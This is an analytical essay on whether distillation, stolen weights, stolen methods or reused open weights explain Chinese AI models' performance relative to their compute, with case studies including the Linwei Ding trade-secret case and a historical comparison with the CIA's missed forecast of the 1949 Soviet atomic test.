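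The exchanges were not all training examples. Zhipu AI used most of its exchanges to clean material it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as their own models' work, and saved some of these answers for training.

If that is true, it can also distort measurements of performance. Someone who tested a Moonshot or DeepSeek model through the company's own service might have been testing Claude without knowing it. Anyone who runs the published weights on their own chips avoids this problem.

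A developer can also distill a model without opening an account. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of using a shell company to run a service that resells access to American models, apparently to collect the conversations. Account records may therefore omit some of what developers collect.

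On September 30, OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of taking part in another campaign to extract its models' reasoning. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence of the connection.

### Official findings and traces in the models

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI go further than Lambert or Ho, calling distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. They mention billions of tokens but do not estimate how much those tokens improved any model.

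Another problem is that its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train V3 and R1 includes Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5, all of which came out after R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available early enough, but the later models can't have helped to train the R1 that drew so much attention in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but then most of the list doesn't help explain the original mismatch.

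The advisory also accuses Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report from the same month says that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable that it describes is Zhipu AI's. It says Moonshot's requests went mostly to Claude Opus. The agencies may have had other evidence, but Anthropic's report does not confirm their claim.

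In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Their investigation focused on American companies, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, that use Chinese models, but they also received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers. Their public conclusion about distillation therefore adds little independent evidence to what the agencies and developers had already published.

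*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes how a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences looked for traces of such training by getting several models to ignore their usual instructions about their identity. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. This is weak evidence that the developers deliberately trained on a rival's outputs, because people have posted many chatbot conversations online and a model can pick up such phrases from ordinary web text.

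US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, and a model trained on another model's outputs can inherit it. A strong watermark would be better evidence than a model calling itself by another model's name. But outsiders would need to see the test, and small traces could also come from web text.

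### The Chinese replies

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed reported them. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba did not reply to the state newspaper Global Times in June. They quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian is a former head of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list three months later.

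Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) had already given a fuller reply in May than the foreign ministry gave when it denied the September advisory. It argues that distillation can bring a student close to its teacher on particular tasks but can't transfer a model's design, and it cites DeepSeek's latent attention as original work. That is correct, since an API returns a model's answers and not its design. But a model with an original design can still get part of its skill from training on a rival's answers.

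Some researchers outside the companies were also sceptical of the theft claims about Kimi K3. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported in July that they pointed to a lack of evidence for distillation, and that some credited the model's technical innovations. Anthropic had not yet published its count of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges.

### The dispute over calling it theft

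On April 23, 2026, the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which it accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The office called for companies and government to share information and proposed exploring ways to hold those responsible accountable. It also acknowledged that much distillation is legitimate.

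The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter unauthorized extraction. Another bipartisan bill would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on resisting distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). As of October, however, the government had not used distillation as grounds for adding any company to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) discusses the measures the government took instead.

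The word "theft" fits some parts of the accused companies' conduct better than others. Anthropic alleges that the proxy services the companies used opened accounts with false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen login credentials. Those acts would be crimes whatever the companies did with the model's answers. But a developer that trained on answers from an account it opened honestly and paid for would have broken its contract with the provider, and would not necessarily have stolen anything.

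OpenAI's terms bar customers from using its models' outputs to "develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China. Lambert notes that terms like OpenAI's have existed for years and that nobody has taken action against the smaller developers who break them. Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University in China, considers the clauses practically unenforceable. Han proposes a Chinese law that would let developers distill foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners object.

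Property law is no clearer. Copyright protects expression, but a distiller mainly wants the model's capabilities. Just Security calls it a novel question whether systematically collected outputs count as trade secrets, since the company sells those outputs to customers one at a time. It considers US computer-fraud law a better fit because of the false credentials, but prosecutors could hardly enforce a judgment against people in China. According to Fudan University, no court has set a clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property.

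The practice is also common outside China. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built two early open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, with outputs from OpenAI's GPT models. Fudan University adds that the American company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That example is weaker because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to build on, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid training rival models on their models' outputs.

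Critics also accuse the American developers of hypocrisy for training on other people's work without asking. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Fortune (2026) recalled the settlement when Anthropic made its accusations. Just Security replies that authors can sue Anthropic in American courts, while the Chinese companies hid behind tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and face no comparable consequences. This is a good argument for acting against the fraud, but it doesn't show that a model's answers are property that someone can steal.

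## What stolen weights and stolen methods would each look like

Copying a rival's secret weights or internal documents is clearly theft, while training on answers the rival sells may or may not be. Someone who steals weights gets a finished model without a training run, whereas someone who steals methods still has to train a model but can skip much of the research that comes before. The two thefts should therefore affect estimates of compute differently.

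### The compute inside a copied model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, pre-training takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A company with 2,000 H100s then copies the weights and publishes them as its own. An analyst who applies the rule to the published model gets the same 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model performs about as well as that much compute would predict, unless the original developer was unusually efficient.

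At 35% utilization, however, 2,000 H100s can perform only about 5.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. The whole run needed 4.5 times that many, which would have taken these chips 13 months.

The thief can hide the supply gap by underreporting the training tokens. If the company claims 9 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, the compute estimate falls to 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which its chips could have supplied. This replaces the supply gap with a performance gap of about 4.5. The spread that Mertens and colleagues measured implies that about one model in seven is at least that efficient, so the claim would be believable. An analyst therefore can't rule out stolen weights just because the reported figures show a performance gap and no supply gap.

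The lie becomes less plausible as the company's real shortage of compute grows. A company with only 200 H100s would have to claim a 45-fold advantage in efficiency, which fewer than 0.5% of models would have by the same measure.

### Other signs of a copied model

Running a model takes much less compute than training it. At 10% utilization, the 2,000 chips in the example could generate about 85 billion tokens a day, or 1,000 tokens each for 85 million people. A company that can serve its model on that scale, but would have needed more than a year to train it, fits the pattern of weight theft. A company that rented a large cluster for training and then gave it up also fits this pattern.

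A thief's models may also improve suddenly. DeepSeek released V2 and V3 before R1, so outsiders could follow its progress, whereas a thief could go from a mediocre model to an excellent one with nothing in between. But a well-funded newcomer with experienced staff could also improve that quickly, and some companies keep their intermediate models private, so their progress can look sudden.

After stealing a model's weights, the thief should stop making progress, because it can't release a better model without training it or stealing again. The copy also contains no information about events after the victim collected its training data. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a copy that matched the best models on the day of the theft would be 7 points behind six months later. This lack of progress can't be seen in the week of a release, when suspicion is usually strongest. A single theft,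 the simplest version of the accusation, can't explain the series of better models that DeepSeek and Moonshot have each released.

Finally, an unmodified copy has the victim's architecture, including the number of layers, their width and the token vocabulary. Outsiders don't know these details for most closed models, but the victim does. A match would mean little if the design were public, since developers copy published designs. Any surviving starting weights could also reveal the victim's random seed.

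If the thief publishes the weights, the victim can compare them directly with its own. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, calculated the overall magnitude of the weights in each layer and checked whether it followed the same pattern from layer to layer in two models. Across more than 110 pairs of open models, pairs built on the same base scored higher than pairs that only came from the same series. The test needs both sets of weights, so outsiders can't run it on a closed model.

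### How a thief could hide the copy

The simplest way to disguise a copy is to train it further. Another trillion tokens would take the 2,000 chips about ten days and add only 2.5% to the original compute. That could change the model's style and extend its knowledge past the date of the theft, but its weights would probably still resemble those of the original. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, found that the pattern of variation across a model's attention layers hardly changed when another developer fine-tuned the model.

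A thief could also keep the weights secret and sell access through an API. Outsiders would then have to estimate the model's size from its speed and price, and a supply gap of 4.5 could easily fall within the error of that estimate. An intelligence agency that used the model only for its own work would leave outsiders no model to examine.

Theft is hardest to detect when the thief uses the stolen model as a teacher. The thief can run it without an account and record its full token probabilities and hidden reasoning, which an API doesn't normally provide. A new model trained on these outputs would have the thief's own architecture and seed. It would show a performance gap, as it would after ordinary distillation, but the victim's account records would contain no trace of the copying.

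### Building on open weights

A developer can legally produce the same supply gap by starting from weights that someone else has published. DeepSeek did this when it trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. Training the 32-billion-parameter version on those answers needed 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which one server with eight H100s could supply in about three days. Alibaba reported pre-training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which would take about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the same version, or about 40 years on that server.

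DeepSeek had far more than one server, but small teams use the same approach. Yoon and colleagues list OpenR1-Qwen-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, two reasoning models that community groups made from Qwen2.5-7B. Large companies do it too. Nvidia made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct from a model Meta had published. These models' names reveal their origin. If a developer didn't credit the original model, an analyst who assumed the developer had done all the training would find a large supply gap.

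Anyone can test whether a model reuses open weights because the candidate originals are public, so an analyst who finds a supply gap should compare the model with the open models that existed at the time before considering stolen weights. The best open models trail the best closed ones, so a developer that started from open weights and matched the best closed model must have added a great deal through its own training or distillation.

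### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In 2025 Yoon and colleagues accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B without saying so. Upcycling means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further. The two models had a correlation of 0.927 on their similarity measure, while most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei's AI lab replied that it had not based Pangu on "incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

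Huawei's own report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), gives 16.5 billion active parameters, 13 trillion training tokens and about 4,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. By the 6ND rule, the training took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Assuming each chip performed 10^14 useful operations a second, the run would have lasted about 37 days. Huawei therefore had enough chips to train Pangu from scratch.

If the accusation is true, Huawei may have started from Qwen and then trained on all 13 trillion tokens. Alibaba's pre-training of Qwen2.5-14B took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total compute behind Pangu would be up to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half of it Alibaba's. To an analyst who counted only Huawei's part, Pangu could seem to perform like a model trained with about twice as much compute, a gap too small to stand out from the normal variation among models.

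Alternatively, Huawei may have trained on far fewer tokens than it reported. If it used one trillion, its own training would have taken about 10^23 FLOP, or three days on the 4,000 chips. This would matter for judging Chinese hardware, because Huawei presented Pangu as the first large-scale model built entirely on Ascend chips, and three days of further training would be much weaker evidence that those chips can sustain a long run.

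Compute estimates can't settle which account is correct. The accusation came from comparing the weights, which was possible only because both companies had published them.

### What stolen methods save

A stolen method might be a way of selecting training text, a set of tasks for reinforcement learning, or a list of settings that keeps a large run from failing. A developer that steals one can skip the experiments and failed runs that led to it, but still has to do the final training run. It needs enough chips for that run, so there is no shortfall between the chips it has and the chips its model required. The model performs better than usual for its compute because the method is better than those other developers typically use.

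A developer that stole training methods should use little compute for research compared with its final training runs. Zhipu AI used 12.3% of its R&D compute budget for final runs. If a developer with the same split stole a recipe that made half of its other research compute unnecessary, the share would rise to 22%, which would look normal because MiniMax's share is 22.6%. If the recipe replaced nine tenths of the research, the share would rise to 58%, which would stand out. But few developers publish accounts that allow this calculation, and a thief could use the saved compute for other experiments, which would hide the sign completely.

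Stolen methods make the thief at most as efficient as the victim, so a thief with a tenth of the victim's compute should still end up about eight months behind, like any other follower with equally good methods. Stolen methods alone are therefore a poor explanation for the most striking mismatches, in which a developer with a tenth of the compute matches last month's best model. They could explain more if combined with distillation.

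The thief also needs time to train, so a model released a few weeks after the theft can't have benefited much.

Good engineering leaves the same traces as stolen methods. So does hiring a researcher who already knows which ideas work, because that spares the developer the same experiments a stolen document would. The difference is how the developer got the information, which can't be determined from the weights or the compute estimate.

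### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented theft of AI methods was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Over about a year starting in May 2022, he copied more than 2,000 pages containing Google's trade secrets to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

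None of this was a trained model or a recipe for one. Software that coordinates chips raises utilization, so its theft would affect the supply side of the estimate. A company that went from 20% to 40% utilization could train the same model with half as many chips, and an analyst who still assumed 20% would conclude that the company had only half the compute the model needed. The effect can't be very large, because a company already at 35% would gain less than a factor of three even if its chips ran at peak speed.

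Ding was meanwhile looking for work in China. The startup Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer in 2022, and the next year he founded his own company, Zhisuan. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) quotes a Zhisuan document as saying "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

Replicating Google's system might have been difficult. The Wire China reports that a recruiter had relayed one Chinese company's concern that Google's systems were mostly built in-house and that Google employees might not adapt well elsewhere. At the trial, an expert for the defence said it was very implausible that anyone could replicate the system or parts of it from the documents. He was testifying for one side, but his general point is sound, because methods designed for Google's chips may save little work for a company that uses different ones. Prosecutors offered no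 evidence that Ding had forwarded the files or opened them after uploading them.

Ding's messages also show that documents and know-how can be hard to separate. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell its engineers about an internal Google library and whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding, who was still working for Google, replied that the rules covered the documents but did not cover a person's knowledge after they had left the job.

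Google almost missed the theft. Ding had pasted the material into Apple's Notes app and turned the notes into PDFs, which removed the labels that Google's monitoring software relied on. In early December 2023, Google noticed a later batch of uploads. An investigator questioned him, had him sign a statement that he had deleted the files, and closed the case. About three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Google then searched its network logs and found the earlier uploads. The evidence came from a tip and Google's own records, and didn't depend on anyone noticing that a model performed suspiciously well.

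In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20 the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The trade-secret convictions stood, although the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

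On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, the investment firm that had backed Zhisuan (China Money Network, 2026, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*).

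### Has anyone found a frontier model built on stolen weights?

Apparently nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model was built on stolen closed weights. The accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other Chinese developers concern chips and model outputs. CNAS names industrial espionage as one of three ways China tries to overcome its compute shortage, but points out that distillation gets around the protections American companies place on their weights because it doesn't require access to the weights.

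The lack of a public case is fairly good evidence that the models Chinese developers have published do not contain stolen weights. Anthropic and OpenAI can compare those weights with their own, and both have publicly accused Chinese companies. A match would support a much more serious charge than distillation, so they would have a strong reason to announce it, though they might stay silent to protect an investigation or to avoid admitting a security failure. The lack of a public case is very weak evidence about models that a thief keeps private.

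### Causes and their traces

The table shows what each cause would typically look like if the developer reported its model's size and training tokens accurately. "Research spending" means spending on experiments relative to the final run, and "serving capacity" compares the chips needed to run the model with the chips outsiders know about.

| Cause | Supply gap | Performance gap | Timing | Research spending | Serving capacity |
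|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercounted chips | Yes | Only if the chips ran experiments or uncounted training | No particular pattern | Looks low if the chips ran experiments | May exceed what known chips allow |
| Better methods | No | Yes | Often builds on earlier models | Normal or high | Normal |
| Distillation | No | Yes | Follows access to the rival's model | Normal or somewhat low | Normal |
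| Tuning to benchmarks | No | Only on the tests it targets | No particular pattern | Normal | Normal |
| Stolen methods | None, or small if they raise utilization | Yes, up to the victim's own efficiency | At least one training run after the theft | Low, unless the thief spends the savings on other research | Normal |
| Stolen weights | Yes | No, unless the victim was unusually efficient | Sudden jump, then a stall | Very low | Enough to serve, too little to train |
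| Reuse of open weights | Yes, if outsiders overlook the original | No, unless the original was unusually efficient | Follows the open release | Low | Enough to serve, perhaps too little to train |

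## The Soviet atomic test of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, almost four years before the date American intelligence considered most likely. Analysts had relied heavily on how much uranium and equipment the Soviets seemed to have. Soviet spies had stolen the design of the American bomb. Historians have since studied records from both sides and can estimate how much of the surprise came from theft and how much from a bad forecast.

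### The forecasts

In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest date by which it was "remotely possible" that the Soviets would have a bomb, and that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The agency's director explained in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that his analysts still had to project from American, British and Canadian experience. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the forecast changed over three years.

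| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | 1950 to 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | Not given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | Not given, but probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

On September 20, 1949, CIA analysts repeated their mid-1953 estimate for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier, and an American weather plane had collected radioactive debris from the test on September 3. Truman announced the test on September 23. Burr (2009) attributes the analysts' error to their lack of contact with scientific intelligence staff.

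Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports other forecasts ranging from two years to never. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the American bomb, told the Senate in late 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted in 1946 that another country could build a bomb in five. People with more access to secrets tended to give later dates. Groves knew, for example, that an Anglo-American trust he had helped create controlled 97% of the world's known uranium.

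### Where the dates came from

The first Soviet bomb, like the one dropped on Nagasaki, used plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. A reactor converts a little of its uranium fuel into plutonium, and a chemical plant then separates the two. To build such a bomb, a country therefore needs uranium metal, a reactor and a separation plant as well as a bomb design. The Americans started their first experimental reactor on December 2, 1942, and tested a bomb on July 16, 1945, about 31 months later.

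In June 1947 American analysts believed that the Soviets had made only enough uranium metal for a similar small reactor. As a worst case, they assumed that the remaining work would take 31 months, as it had taken the Americans. That gave a date of January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit". Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the lower limit in later forecasts depended on a guess that the Soviet reactor had started in mid- to late 1947.

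The first Soviet reactor had actually started on December 25, 1946. Adding the time the Americans took to get from their first reactor to a bomb gives early August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet test. The close match is partly luck, because the Soviets had a stolen design to work from but also serious production troubles. Still, most of the error in the estimate's earliest date came from using the wrong start date for the reactor. The estimate's most probable date was a worse mistake, because it implied that the Soviets would take about three years longer than the Americans over the same step.

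### Counting the ore

The analysts expected delay largely because they thought the Soviets were short of uranium. In June 1947 they estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in stock and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. Western governments were also blocking exports of vacuum pumps and other equipment, and the analysts assumed these controls were working.

The Soviets really were short of good uranium ore. The richest ore under American control was at least half uranium, but *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days* (Ichikawa, 2021) gives grades of 0.05% to 0.07% for Soviet mines in 1946. That year one Central Asian enterprise mined 18,000 tons of ore to get 7 tons of uranium. By the end of 1946, Soviet mines had supplied less than half the uranium needed for the country's first experimental reactor.

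But poor ore still contains uranium, and Stalin was willing to use enormous amounts of labor to extract it. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the atomic project, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). Many of the mines were in East Germany. The American estimates of reserves came from geological surveys made before the war, when uranium had few uses and hardly anyone had looked for it. A month after the test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence complained that his colleagues had estimated the supply "entirely on geologic reasoning".

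By July 1949 the analysts had noticed the foreign mines. A State Department note that month estimates Soviet supply at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year (about 480 to 720 tons of uranium), more than 80% of it from Eastern Europe. Ichikawa gives output for 1950 as about 2,080 tons, which must mean uranium content, because that much Soviet ore would have contained little more than a ton of uranium. Output was growing fast, but it would have had to triple in about a year for the American estimate to be right. The estimated total therefore seems too low, although the analysts expected 200 to 250 tons of oxide a year from Czechoslovakia, at least twice what it delivered in 1949.

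The count was also a poor way to predict the date of the first bomb, which needed only a small part of the total. Ichikawa reports that the first experimental reactor and the first plutonium reactor together required about 150 tons of uranium metal, and the 514 tons of oxide in the 1947 estimate contained nearly three times as much uranium. Even if the analysts had been right about the reserves, a shortage of ore would have limited the number of Soviet bombs much more than the date of the first test. Analysts who compare a country's chips with the needs of a single training run face the same problem.

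### The calcium from Bitterfeld

American and British intelligence could also use Soviet demand for metallic calcium to estimate how much uranium the Soviets were processing. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, told the Americans that the factory had begun making 500 kilograms of the metal a day. By mid-January the Americans had confirmed that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, distilled to high purity. American companies made only three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses.

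Calcium can strip the fluorine from uranium fluoride and leave uranium metal. The calcium has to be very pure, because traces of elements such as boron would absorb neutrons and stop a reactor from working. The Soviet specifications allowed less than one part per million of boron. An American laboratory tested calcium samples from the Bitterfeld factory and found them pure enough to make reactor fuel. In July 1947 a source inside the factory provided shipping papers for three railcars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where the German chemist Nikolaus Riehl was making uranium metal for the Soviets.

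The factory's engineers had also designed calcium plants for the Soviets to build in the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt describes how the analysts used the capacity of those plants to estimate the amount of uranium, and then the reactors it could supply. The last row of the table is the reactors' yearly fuel multiplied by the analysts' assumed yield of 200 to 400 grams of plutonium per ton.

| Step | Quantity |
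|---|---|
| Distilled calcium | 25 tons a month |
| Uranium metal it could produce | 50 to 60 tons a month, or 600 to 720 tons a year |
| Fuel for two 250-megawatt reactors | 500 tons a year, plus 200 tons for the first loading |
| Plutonium from a year's fuel | 100 to 200 kilograms |

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so this would have been enough for roughly 16 to 33 bombs a year. One bomb would have required the plutonium from only 15 to 30 tons of fuel, although the reactor needed a much larger load to run at all.

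The calcium evidence conflicted with the ore estimate. In mid-1949 the Soviets had about 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal. The analysts calculated from the ore that the Soviets probably had 850 tons of uranium and possibly 1,320. They forecast only one large graphite reactor, or else a heavy-water reactor. In 1947, when the calcium first pointed to two reactors, they had taken the mismatch as a sign that the Soviets could not carry out their plan. Lowenhaupt calls this "hubris", because nobody considered that the Soviets might know what they were doing and that the ore estimate might be too low.

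Steury finds it incredible that the CIA paid so little attention to the Bitterfeld reports, and Burr writes that the analysts failed to consider them. Lowenhaupt, however, recalls that in 1948 and 1949 the analysts used the data as fast as they could organize it. His account is more convincing on this point because the calcium figures appear in the June 1947 report, although the analysts trusted this evidence less than the geology.

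Trusting the calcium evidence more would have improved their estimate of the program's size, but not of the date of the first test, since a country can order fuel for two reactors long before either one runs. The size estimate would still have been wrong at first, because the first plutonium reactor had a power of 100 megawatts and Soviet reactors did not reach a total of perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts until the mid-1950s.

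A different clue from Bitterfeld could have corrected the date. In November 1946 the Soviets sent the factory purity limits they had apparently calculated from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced these with more realistic ones. At the time, the analysts thought the new limits came from tests on a partial model of a reactor. Lowenhaupt later realized that the Soviets had changed the limits because their experimental reactor had started in December. This interpretation would have moved the earliest date for a bomb to the summer of 1949.

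### The wrong kind of reactor

A plutonium reactor that runs on natural uranium also needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium atoms. The two practical choices were very pure graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. By July 1949 the Americans had proof of a large Soviet program to make heavy water, but had not heard even a rumor of suitable graphite. According to the State Department note, the Soviets could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951 if they used only heavy water.

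The Soviets made the plutonium for their first bomb in a graphite reactor. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had told Stalin in 1946 that graphite would be quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The analysts had counted heavy-water plants because those were what they could see. They still considered graphite possible, so they kept mid-1950 as their earliest date for a Soviet bomb.

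The calcium's purity also hinted at a graphite reactor, since it was high enough for one and a heavy-water reactor could have tolerated more impurities. The analysts drew no conclusion from this because the Americans had used equally pure uranium in both kinds of reactor. They also had evidence of a finished chemical plant that looked suitable for extracting plutonium. The State Department note warns that they might have misinterpreted this evidence, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract.

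### Explaining the surprise

Some officials at first refused to believe there had been a bomb. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson thought a Soviet reactor might have exploded. In October 1949 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that his agency had been wrong by only a few months. He was measuring from the earliest date, and the committee's chairman answered by reading out the mid-1953 forecast.

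Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, identifies six explanations that came up at the hearing, none of which gave Soviet scientists credit for their ability:

- The US government had published too much in the Smyth Report, its 1945 account of the Manhattan Project.
- The Soviets had started before 1945.
- Spies had stolen the secret.
- The Soviets had found uranium in other countries, or Americans had sent it to them.
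- They had saved time by ignoring safety.
- Captured German scientists had done the work.

Houghton argues that Americans preferred these explanations because they had long considered Soviet science second-rate. Hillenkoetter warned the committee that it was deluding itself if it assumed Russian scientists were "dumb or something", but the discussion soon moved on.

Several of the explanations were partly true. Kurchatov had led a small research project since early 1943, most of the early uranium came from Eastern Europe, and Riehl received the highest Soviet honor for his work on uranium metal. The claim about American shipments was much weaker. The amounts Houghton lists from later testimony total about 0.6 tons of uranium metal and compounds, less than half a percent of what the first two reactors needed.

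At the hearing, Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets could "stumble on to the very best way" to build a bomb without help. He was right to suspect help, but his evidence was weak. The Smyth Report had already published which production methods had worked, and competent physicists could have chosen the same method for the same reasons.

In February 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, confessed to spying for the Soviets. Espionage then became the dominant explanation for the early test. In 1951 the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, wrote that the Soviets had stolen "the basic secrets of nuclear fission". The confession was much stronger evidence of theft than the early test had been, but it did not show how much time the Soviets had saved. Many people assumed that theft fully explained why the test came sooner than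 expected. By contrast, CIA analysts still held in July 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project, according to Steury.

Groves thought that theft would matter little because production was the hardest part of building a bomb. According to War on the Rocks, he wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would have needed more than a decade even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints at the end of the war. He was right about production but badly wrong about how long it would take. One essay in the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies* suggests that people like Groves also had a political motive for predicting a slow Soviet program, because it supported the case for competing with Moscow instead of cooperating.

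### What espionage saved

Burr, citing Holloway's history of the Soviet program, says espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, and the forecast's most probable date of mid-1953 would still have been about two to three years too late. On this estimate, theft accounts for about a quarter to a half of the 46-month error.

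Stolen information spared the Soviets some dead ends. In late 1942 Kurchatov read a secret British report and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. He could not tell most of his colleagues about the intelligence, so he suggested promising lines of research as if they were his own ideas, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Before they had any plutonium of their own to test, the Soviets also learned from Fuchs that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which rules out the simplest bomb design.

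Second, Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb. Yulii Khariton, the chief Soviet designer, told The Independent that his team had been working on its own design but decided to build the American one first because it had already worked. A tested design was also safer for the scientists, who answered to Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, and could have been killed if the bomb failed.

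The design was useless without plutonium, which the Soviets had to make themselves. Holloway says they shut down their first plutonium reactor for a year because of technical problems and had no highly enriched uranium, the other possible bomb material, until 1951. Although the test came earlier than the Americans expected, it was about two years behind the Soviet schedule, since Kurchatov had originally planned to have bombs ready in 1947.

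Captured material also saved time. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town and shipped it to the Soviet Union. Kurchatov thought it brought the first experimental reactor forward by a year. That year can't simply be added to the time saved by espionage, since delays in different parts of the project might have overlapped. But this one find may have saved about as much time as all the spying did, by the lower estimate.

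The Soviets could use the stolen information because they had strong physicists. By 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of the right kind of uranium. Holloway believes that the Soviets could have built a bomb without espionage, though more slowly.

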